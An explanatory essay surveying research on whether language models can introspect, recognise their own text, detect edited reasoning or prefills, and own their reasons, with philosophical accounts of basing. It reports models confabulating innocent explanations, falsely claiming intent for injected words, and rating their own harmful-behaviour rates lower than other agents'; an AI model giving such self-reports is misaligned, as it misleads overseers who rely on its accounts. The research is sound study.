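Claude had learned from text in which people explain addition this way, and none of that text could have described Claude's own pathways. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, which an onlooker could do equally well.

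Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this theory, since any other chatbot could have given the same account of how Claude adds. If a model draws on its own internal workings when it explains itself, it should be able to describe itself better than another model can. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second letter. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained on GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the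 time, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports the related finding that a model trained to explain itself described its changed behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to describe.

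But the advantage disappeared on a question closer to the hospital's: whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Being swayed by a user's doubt is more like being swayed by the order of two résumés than like having a certain second letter in a reply. Llama learned to predict whether it would abandon its answer with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%.

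A model might also predict itself well just because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence to another in two ways. The first used the probabilities it gave the sentences:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

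In the second test, Song and colleagues asked the model which of two sentences was better English. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one of the same kind trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity.

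Results from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fit this explanation too, although the researchers present them as evidence for privileged access. They trained several models to describe what activates individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and another model scored the descriptions:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
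|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow requests | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better than the larger model and the unrelated one, but its two closest relatives did just as well. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping from Llama-3.1-8B's activations to the larger model's. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from representing information the same way, which close relatives also do.

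Other experiments leave the dispute open. In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models with no special training predicted their own outputs better on average than other models did. The tasks included naming a later word in their own reply. But the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. Another experiment tested temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models could judge their own temperature no better than they could judge another model's.

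*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. A model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input, and the model must also represent those states as its own. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold. The rule fails the second condition because it could be reliable without any self-monitoring.

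They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success at the task didn't require access to the activations. Similar success by the hospital's model therefore wouldn't show that it has inside information. The second condition matters less to the hospital, which could use an accurate report of why the model chose B even if a simple mechanism produced it.

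### Explaining one decision and describing a general habit

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations of particular decisions. Eighteen models made judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained them. Five other models then predicted their decisions in cases that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

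gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of between 11.0% and 36.5%.

To look for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 models, this reduced the gain from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the other models' explanations still provided most of the gain.

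Even this advantage may not come from a model looking back at a decision it has already made. The researchers varied whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer, and many of the models could draw on reasoning they had already written. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. The experiment also didn't use explanations from very similar models, so similarity could account for some of the advantage.

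Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Models do worse when they describe their general habits. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure or misuse a tool. They compared the predictions with measured behaviour across nine sets of tests:

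| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and zero would mean no such relationship. The models' predictions about themselves seem to come from a rough idea of how AI assistants behave. Given only a description, the models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a statement from the hospital's model that it never favours the first résumé is poor evidence that it doesn't.

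Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network can represent a property of a single answer while producing it, but may not represent a rate across many situations anywhere. This could explain why Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage and Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. It would also make asking the model why it chose B more promising than asking how it usually chooses.

### How after-the-fact explanations compare with other kinds

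A model's account of a single answer may still tell a reader little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions when GPT-5-mini saw each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Change, in percentage points |
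|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's after-the-fact explanation | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The word or phrase that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The second question could be about something quite different, so even an accurate explanation of the first answer might not have helped predict the second. Chain of thought has an advantage because it often includes other relevant facts from the passage. One model's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any model's answers.

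*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that explanations also improved people's predictions, though how much they helped predictors in general depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

The researchers found the most influential sentence by altering parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed, without asking the model for its reasons. That sentence was several times as useful to GPT-5-mini as the explanation the model gave afterwards.

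## Can a model recognise reasoning that it wrote itself?

Suppose the hospital starts a new conversation, pastes in the list of B's three qualifications and asks the model whether it wrote the list. The model has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to judge from the text. A person with only the list and some samples of the model's writing would face much the same task. Researchers call this authorship verification, which means deciding whether a particular author wrote a text.

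### How style can identify a writer

In *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, Suddaby and Ross (2026) apply the usual methods to a famous authorship dispute. The novel appeared anonymously in 1818, and a few writers have claimed that Mary Shelley's husband, the poet Percy Shelley, wrote it. Suddaby and Ross compare how often the candidates use very common words, such as "the", "and" and "of". These words mean little on their own, so how often a writer uses them depends more on habit than on the subject.

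One standard measure, Burrows' Delta, puts the word frequencies on a common scale and averages the differences between texts. Suppose a disputed text has the values 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for three words, and an author's known works have 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the average distance is 0.3. Using 200 common words, Suddaby and Ross found that *Frankenstein* was 0.642 from Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 from those of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 from Percy Shelley's.

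The smallest distance shows only which candidate is closest, and the real author may not be among the candidates. The impostors method gives a yes or no for one suspected author:

1. Collect texts that the suspected author definitely wrote, and texts by other people, the "impostors".
2. Pick half of the impostors' texts and half of the word frequencies at random.
3. Check whether the disputed text is closer to one of the suspect's texts than to any of the chosen impostors' texts.
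4. Repeat this 100 times. The score is the share of rounds that the suspect wins.

An author who resembles the disputed text in only a few words will lose many of the rounds that leave those words out. Mary Shelley won every round and scored 1. Godwin scored 0.05 and Percy Shelley scored zero. Suddaby and Ross count a score above 0.78 as a yes, a score below 0.20 as a no, and anything in between as undecided. They also tried the method on 11 undisputed works by the two Shelleys, and the real author scored 1 each time.

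Another approach turns a score into a measure of the strength of the evidence, called a log-likelihood ratio:

log(probability of this score if the author is the same / probability of this score if the authors differ)

If a score is eight times as likely when two texts have the same author as when they have different authors, the log-likelihood ratio is log 8, or about 2.1. A ratio near zero means the score is about equally likely either way. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) used these ratios to test whether language models prompted to imitate a person's style could fool such methods, and found that they could not.

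The impostors method would be hard to apply to the hospital's list. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), it can work on texts as short as 500 words, but the list's three qualifications take up far less. The method also struggles when texts differ in topic and genre (*Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models*, 2017). Suddaby and Ross, for example, had to leave out Percy Shelley's essays because they were so unlike his novels. The hospital would therefore need other hiring recommendations by the same model, and more by different models to serve as impostors.

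Unlike a human writer, a language model assigns a probability to any text. It should assign higher probabilities to its own text, giving it a lower perplexity. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used perplexity to separate models' summaries of news articles from people's, and compared this method with a classifier that used the model's activations. The classifier worked about equally well at almost every layer, so information about authorship seems to be available throughout the network. Low perplexity is weaker evidence of authorship, since a model also assigns high probabilities to clichés written by people.

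None of these methods can show what produced a decision. Mary Shelley copied out several of her husband's works, including *Prometheus Unbound*, so her handwriting on a page doesn't prove that she composed the words. Style is better evidence of who composed them, because copying a text preserves its word frequencies. But if Percy had thought of the monster and Mary had written every sentence, the style would still be hers. Likewise, the hospital's list could have the same style whether the model chose B because of the qualifications or because of the order of the résumés.

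### Recognising a text without remembering it

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares a model recognising its own writing to a person who no longer remembers painting a picture but can still tell that it isn't a Van Gogh. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably distinguish its own writing from people's, and that models judging the quality of texts favoured their own. But Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly claimed as their own whichever text they thought was better, and Bai and colleagues found that ten leading models tended to attribute texts to well-known model families, whoever had written them.

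In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in several ways to try to explain the disagreement. In one test, a model saw two answers to the same request and had to pick the one it had written. In another, it had to pick the better one. The two choices were closely related. Depending on the type of text, how often models preferred their own answers accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised those answers.

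A model that always claims the better answer as its own will look very good at recognising itself when the other author is weak, and worse than chance when the other author is strong. St. Amand and colleagues found this pattern, but quality didn't fully explain their results. They used ratings from people's votes to estimate how each model would do against an equally strong one. In the two-answer test, 21 of 23 estimates were above 50%, 17 of them clearly. The researchers didn't control for length or correctness, so models may have relied partly on those cues rather than on style.

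They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to claim text by a different model, Qwen3-30B, as its own. It learned to do so, even on kinds of test that the training hadn't included. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise a style and claim it whether or not the style is its own, so it can correctly claim authorship without any special knowledge of itself.

### Detecting edits to a chain of thought

None of those texts were chains of thought. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tests whether models recognise their own reasoning well enough to tell when someone has changed it. The researchers tested four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on questions from graduate-level science, a range of academic subjects and competition maths.

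The researchers edited chains of reasoning in six ways. They inserted an irrelevant step, deleted one step, deleted the second half, reworded one step, reworded the whole chain, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. To test detection, they edited half of the chains and asked the model whether each one had been edited, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The models did no better than guessing when they weren't warned that someone might have edited the reasoning. They usually did slightly better with a warning, but often not by a statistically significant margin. Even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, most results on the science and academic questions were no better than chance. The models were no more reliable when asked to point out changes while still reasoning.

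The researchers then repeated some of the tests with reasoning that other models had written. If a model could recognise its own way of reasoning, it should have detected edits to its own text more easily. The difference was not significant for any of the four models, though GPT-OSS and Kimi scored higher on other models' reasoning.

In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit the reasoning contained and asked where it was. The models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a reworded or missing step only a few per cent of the time. Any attentive reader could find an irrelevant step, because it has nothing to do with the problem. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the others, detection fell well below chance.

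Replacing the whole chain comes closest to the hospital's question, because another model's reasoning can be coherent. The models also did poorly on this test. The study couldn't include the leading closed models because their developers don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning.

### Noticing inserted text and resisting it

Some closed models accept a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested eight models, open and closed, on everyday preferences, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether it had written all of its earlier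 text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was. It never denied writing text that it had written in the conversation. The average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text was therefore between about 55% and 68%, while a model that always claimed authorship would get 50%.

These detection rates are more impressive than they look, because Claude had also written the inserted text, in a separate conversation where the researchers asked it to argue for the option it didn't prefer. "Not me" was correct only in the sense that Claude hadn't written the text in the current conversation. The text was in Claude's own style, so Claude had fewer clues than it would have had with another writer's text.

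Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model resisted the insertion by returning to its usual preference. Noticing and resisting often came apart:

| Where the inserted text was | Claude noticed it but went along with it | Claude resisted it without noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| The opening of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Its reasoning | 11% | 25% |

(For Claude, "reasoning" here means a block of visible text marked as thinking, since outsiders can't edit its real reasoning.)

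Noticing an insertion and resisting it seem to depend on different features of the text. When the researchers had other models reword an insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Claude would notice it rose almost fivefold, but the odds that it would resist hardly changed. Whether the text argued against Claude's preference had a much greater effect on resistance than on noticing. So if the hospital inserted an argument for A and the model still recommended B, this wouldn't show that it had recognised the argument as someone else's, because it might just have gone back to preferring B.

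### Why the results conflict

The choice of models explains part of the difference between the two studies. Four of the eight models in the preference test almost never noticed an insertion, and three of those were open-weight, like all the models in the study of edited reasoning. Cues that work for one model may not work for another. Rewording by another model made all three Claude models in the test notice insertions more often but made no difference to Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

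Recognition also depends on the task. Different models may solve a maths problem by much the same steps, so another model's solution may contain few signs of who wrote it. A model can more easily tell that it didn't write an argument for an option it never chooses. In Wang and colleagues' tests with longer transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at identifying its own work in software repair but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

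Some of this apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, not from the writing itself. Claude sometimes mentioned the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its answers.

GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were also more likely to say that they had written a software repair if it had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied writing nearly everything in the repair transcripts, including most of its own successful repairs. If the hospital's list contained an obvious mistake, a model that tends to claim good work might deny having written the list because of the mistake, whether or not it was the author.

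The wording of the question also has a large effect. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 35% in the main test. But warning models in advance also made them disown more of their own text. In another test, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, with some replies replaced by text from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 80% chance of rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original. The models almost never mentioned the replacements when they were only asked to continue the conversations.

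A model's failure to mention an edit is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected one, and Kang and colleagues' finding that attention adjusts after an edit makes that evidence weaker. To find out what the network detects, researchers have to look at its predictions and activations.

### More certain about its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured models' certainty about the next token as the models read different texts. They used entropy, the same measure that Wan and colleagues applied to models' first answers. Lower entropy means greater certainty.

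Five models from different developers each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. This held even when the researchers told all five to write as pirates, so the effect doesn't depend on a model's usual writing style. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

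The effect also depends on training. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is available at several stages of training. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. A difference appeared after it was trained on examples of good replies, but only when the text was in the model's own turn. Later training extended the effect to text in other positions.

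Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition. A simpler account is that a model's own wording is more predictable to it, and that predictable text makes it more certain about what comes next. They found evidence for this mechanism. The network represents how surprising each token is, and steering its activations towards higher surprise made its next predictions less certain. This mechanism could work in a network that doesn't represent who wrote the text.

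### Checking a word against an earlier intention

Models can sometimes report explicitly that text was inserted, and this seems to work differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they started its answer for it with "Haggis is". When they asked the model to check its answer, it reported that someone had supplied the opening.

The researchers then replaced the model's activations at the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Across the five topics tested, the probability that the model reported the opening as inserted had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the other. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen another food, giving it the activations from the haggis question could make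 it report an insertion that hadn't happened.

The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to check it. The researchers conclude that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to give a report. They also divided the change into the part that involved surprise and certainty and the part that didn't. The second part reproduced the whole effect on the report, while the first had none. This is good evidence that explicit reports don't depend on the mechanism that makes models more certain about their own text.

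It is less clear what the model compares its answer with. Asvin G. and Lindsey think the model compares it with a stored intention to write about a particular food. But the new activations came from a question that named haggis, so the model may instead have checked whether the answer fitted the question.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to separating these possibilities. Claude read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. The experimenter then repeated the test, but while Claude read the sentence, they added to its activations a direction that represents bread. Claude now often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason the word had come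 to mind.

Adding a random concept instead didn't have the same effect, so Claude wasn't just responding to any disturbance. Adding the bread concept after the word had appeared didn't have the same effect either. Claude could still copy out the original sentence, so it probably hadn't misread the sentence as being about bread. The best explanation is that Claude used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word.

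The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and required adding the concept in a particular range of layers, slightly over halfway through the network. It shows that a model can use information about what it was going to say, which an outside reader doesn't have. But Claude's claim was false, since the experimenter had chosen the word. If a model checks its list of qualifications this way, it may be able to tell that the list fits what it was going to write, but the check wouldn't show whether the qualifications were why it chose B.

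### Reacting to a change without knowing the cause

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed models' text as they wrote it, replacing each "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "doormat". The model then had to continue from the changed text. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models on 100 simple factual questions, with 100 different replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", which refers to a shared false memory.

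Cetoli measured the reaction inside the model using surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an untouched answer. A rise of 0.54 means a typical token was about 40% less probable. The replacements therefore disturbed the models, but an odd word in the user's question might have done the same, so the rise isn't evidence that the models recognised the word as not their own.

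The written reactions varied much more. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers included a remark that a word was out of place. A large internal reaction didn't make a remark more likely. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise in surprisal but commented on the odd word in only 13% of its answers. Most answers became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the word.

In fewer than 0.1% of answers, the model stated that one word had been replaced with another. When models tried to explain the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause. One model blamed a typo in the user's question. Another, whose answer about the days of the week ended in "Rowboat", wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised. Gemma 3 claimed that it had been trying to be playful. These last two models took responsibility for the replacement word, like the people and models in Wu's experiments who defended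 choices they hadn't made.

The models had little chance to give the right explanation. Nobody had told them that a program might change their words, and the program went on replacing "the" while they tried to explain. Typos also cause stray words much more often than such programs do. The causes the models invented were reasonable guesses about text in general, but not reports of what had happened.

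### Sticking to an answer labelled as its own

A model may also treat text differently because something in the conversation identifies the text as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After Gemma answered, it received advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma then answered again.

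In half of the tests, the model could see its first answer. In the others, the researchers replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also increased the model's confidence in it, although the answer provided no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, were also more likely to keep their first answers when they could see them.

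The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer had come from another model of similar size. Gemma now changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which isn't a significant difference. The effect therefore depended on the answer's apparent source.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. When the researchers showed it the wrong answer as its own, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, including some where the advice supported that answer.

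The visible answer was a single letter, which has no style to recognise. Gemma treated the letter as its own because of where it appeared and what the researchers said about it. If the hospital put a forged recommendation of A in the model's earlier turn, the model might stick to A for the same reason.

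## What would make a reason the model's own?

Gemma kept to an answer more often when it appeared to be its own. But labeling someone else's reason as your own doesn't make it yours. A spokesperson can defend a decision fluently without sharing, or even knowing, the motives of the people who made it. Philosophers disagree about what the spokesperson lacks. They developed their accounts for people, but each account implies something the hospital could check about the recommendation of B.

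### Having a reason and acting for it

A person can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different reason. In a 1963 essay, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act for a reason only if that reason causes them to act. A reason, for Davidson, combines a favourable attitude, such as wanting to light the room, with a belief that the act will serve it, such as believing that the switch turns on the light. In one of his examples, someone who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain but would also be glad to be rid of him, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the act.

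On this account, B's certificate was the model's reason only if the recommendation was caused by something like a preference for trained buyers and something like a belief that B is trained. Interventions can test the causal part, but whether a model has preferences and beliefs at all is a separate dispute.

Davidson later showed that causation isn't enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. This desire and belief caused the act they would justify, but he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how attitudes must cause an act to be the reasons for it.

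*Reasons for Action* (2011) objects that Davidson's answer makes it hard to understand what part the agent's own reasons play in explaining an action. The hospital's case suggests why. A manager who hires B will cite a fact about B, the certificate, whereas Davidson explains the hiring by the manager's own attitudes and beliefs.

Philosophers of knowledge face a similar problem with beliefs, and they call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. You suddenly see Sylvia, get flustered, drop your tea and scald your leg, and so believe that your leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helps cause that belief, but it isn't your reason for it.

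The encyclopedia describes several ways of excluding such cases. One, from Kevin McCain, counts only direct causes, which excludes the sight of Sylvia because it causes the belief through the spilled tea. The reasons must also be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes. This account handles redundancy well, which is a problem for editing tests. Suppose the qualifications and the order of the résumés both directly caused the recommendation, and either would have been enough. The qualifications would still count, even though removing them would change nothing. But if the order worked only by making the written comparison lopsided, McCain's account would exclude the order, and the recommendation would be based on the lopsided comparison alone.

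Ru Ye requires instead that a reason cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. B's certificate would have to influence the model's decision because the model treats it as relevant to buying medical supplies. Ye's condition would fail if the word "certificate" favoured any candidate, whatever the certificate was for. John Turri requires the causal link to express a cognitive habit, such as a pattern of inference. The hospital could look for such a habit by testing the model on many similar candidates.

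A case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971 suggests that a reason for a belief needn't cause it. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. A tarot reading convinces the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and sees that it does. But the argument alone would not have convinced the lawyer, who badly wants one culprit for all eight murders. The lawyer still believes the client is innocent only because of faith in the cards. Lehrer thinks that the lawyer can still know, from the argument, that the client is innocent.

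Bondy and Carter report in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that the case has divided epistemologists ever since. Alvin Goldman denies that the lawyer's belief is knowledge if the cards alone determine it. Another reply is that the case is impossible, because nobody could accept an argument's premises and see that they prove its conclusion without being persuaded by it. A language model can at least appear to do this. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then denied it, so the conclusive evidence it had written down didn't determine its answer.

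Marshall Swain tries to accommodate the lawyer example by counting a belief as based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose the order of the résumés produced the recommendation, but the qualifications would have produced it if the order hadn't. Swain's account could then count the recommendation as based on the qualifications. The hospital might accept this, since B would win in either order. But the qualifications still wouldn't have led the model to choose B, so Goldman's verdict fits the hospital's question better.

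Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) also describes accounts that appeal to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. On a simple version of such an account, the hospital's model could not confabulate, because any reason it offered for B would count as its reason.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) begins with how people know their own attitudes. *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility* (Moya, 2006) traces the book's central idea to an example by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider armies and treaties, not your own psychology. You answer a question about your belief by answering a question about the world, which Moran calls transparency. Once you reach a conclusion, you don't have to do anything more to make it your belief.

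Moran thinks this is why people can speak about their own beliefs with special authority. Their beliefs are up to them because what they believe depends on how they view the reasons. Someone who learns in therapy what they believe about their father may be right, but knows it only as an observer would. By this standard, a model that predicts from statistics that it will choose B doesn't speak with that authority. It would have to look at the résumés and decide, and its conclusion would have to determine what it recommends.

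Moran's account also helps explain why after-the-fact explanations mislead. "Why B?" can mean "What are the reasons to choose B?" or "What led the model to choose B?" A model that rereads the résumés and names B's best points answers the first question properly. If the hospital meant the second, the same answer may be a confabulation.

In *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, Golob discusses a related objection by Nishi Shah and David Velleman. A person who asks what you believe may want to know what you believed before the question came up. If you answer by thinking the matter through, you may change the state the question was about. The same problem arises when someone asks a model about a recommendation it made yesterday.

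Christopher Peacocke objects that making up one's mind doesn't always fix what one believes. Someone may judge, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from their own country, while their hiring decisions make it clear that they don't really believe it. Similarly, if the model concluded that experience matters more than the order of the résumés, the hospital would still have to check whether its next hundred recommendations were consistent with that.

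Moya sees a danger of circularity or regress. People who deliberate seem to need some knowledge of the reasons they are weighing, so if they could know those reasons only by deliberating, they could never begin. Golob defends Moran against several objections but thinks one remains, that it is unclear how a conclusion about the world becomes a claim about oneself. The difference between "B is the better candidate" and "I think B is the better candidate" matters for language models because a model can learn to put "I think" in front of any sentence.

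### Standing behind a reason

Robert Brandom emphasizes speakers' obligations to one another. In his account, to assert something is to make a move in a shared practice whose participants track one another's commitments and entitlements. An assertion commits the speaker to whatever follows from it. Giving a reason means making further assertions that entitle the speaker to the original one.

If the model says that B is better because of the certificate, it commits itself to counting the same certificate in C's favour, other things being equal. If the hospital finds that the certificate is forged, the model is no longer entitled to its claim and must find other support or withdraw it. GPT-5.2 failed this kind of test in the swerving-car dilemma, where it dropped its principle of not taking active measures when the men and women swapped places. It should have explained what made the two cases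 different or retracted the principle.

One complaint about Brandom's theory is that nobody understands its basic concepts, commitment and entitlement, well enough to build on them. A more serious problem in the hospital case is that a spokesperson could defend every statement and withdraw any that proved false, even though the decision had causes other than the reasons given. Brandom's account may explain what it takes to stand behind a reason without showing whether the reason affected the decision.

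In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that moral responsibility requires guidance control, which means that the process producing an act must respond appropriately to reasons and must be the agent's own. In the chapter *Taking Responsibility*, they propose that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which depends partly on how they see themselves. For example, someone who has taken responsibility for acting on practical reasoning owns the acts that come from such reasoning, including ones they have not yet thought of.

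Someone else can instil an agent's view of itself. For example, a developer could train a model to write "I take responsibility for my recommendations" without changing how it makes them. Alfred Mele rules out some such cases by requiring that an agent's values not come from a process that bypassed its capacity to evaluate them rationally. This requirement is hard to apply to a model, because training creates whatever capacity for evaluation the model has.

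In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom discusses Fischer's view that a man can be responsible for his decisions even if someone deliberately arranged their causes at the beginning of his life. On this view, he isn't responsible if someone manipulates him directly at the time, and Fischer can explain this by saying that the process isn't the man's own. Ordinary training looks more like the early arrangement, while steering a model's activations as it compares the résumés looks like direct manipulation. The comparison isn't exact, because the man goes on to live a life after the arrangement, whereas a model may make its first recommendation as soon as training ends.

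### What would the owner be?

These accounts assume it is clear who the agent is. With a language model, there are at least three candidates: the trained network, a single run of that network, and the assistant character whose replies the network writes.

The network lasts from one conversation to the next, so it is the natural place to look for stable habits. But the same network may recommend B in one conversation and A in another, with good arguments each time. This is a contradiction if the reasons belong to the network, but only a disagreement between two runs if each run has its own reasons.

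Within a run, particular words and activations lead to a particular recommendation. The run ends with the conversation, so it can't be consistent from one hospital to the next. Two runs can also diverge by chance, as in the secret-number game, so a difference between their answers needn't come from anything only one of them had.

People usually address the assistant, and the assistant appears to make and withdraw claims. But the network that writes the assistant's words can also write as a pirate or as both sides of an argument. In a novel, a detective's reasons explain why the detective arrests the butler, while the novelist's decisions explain why those words are on the page. The assistant's reasons might be like the detective's. The comparison fails to the extent that the network actually chooses candidates by the considerations it writes for the assistant, because those considerations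 would then explain the network's output as well as the assistant's choice.

For a single recommendation, "the model" is probably best understood as the network as it operates in that conversation, writing as the assistant. The causal question is then whether the reason produced the recommendation in that run. A single run can't establish how the assistant always decides.

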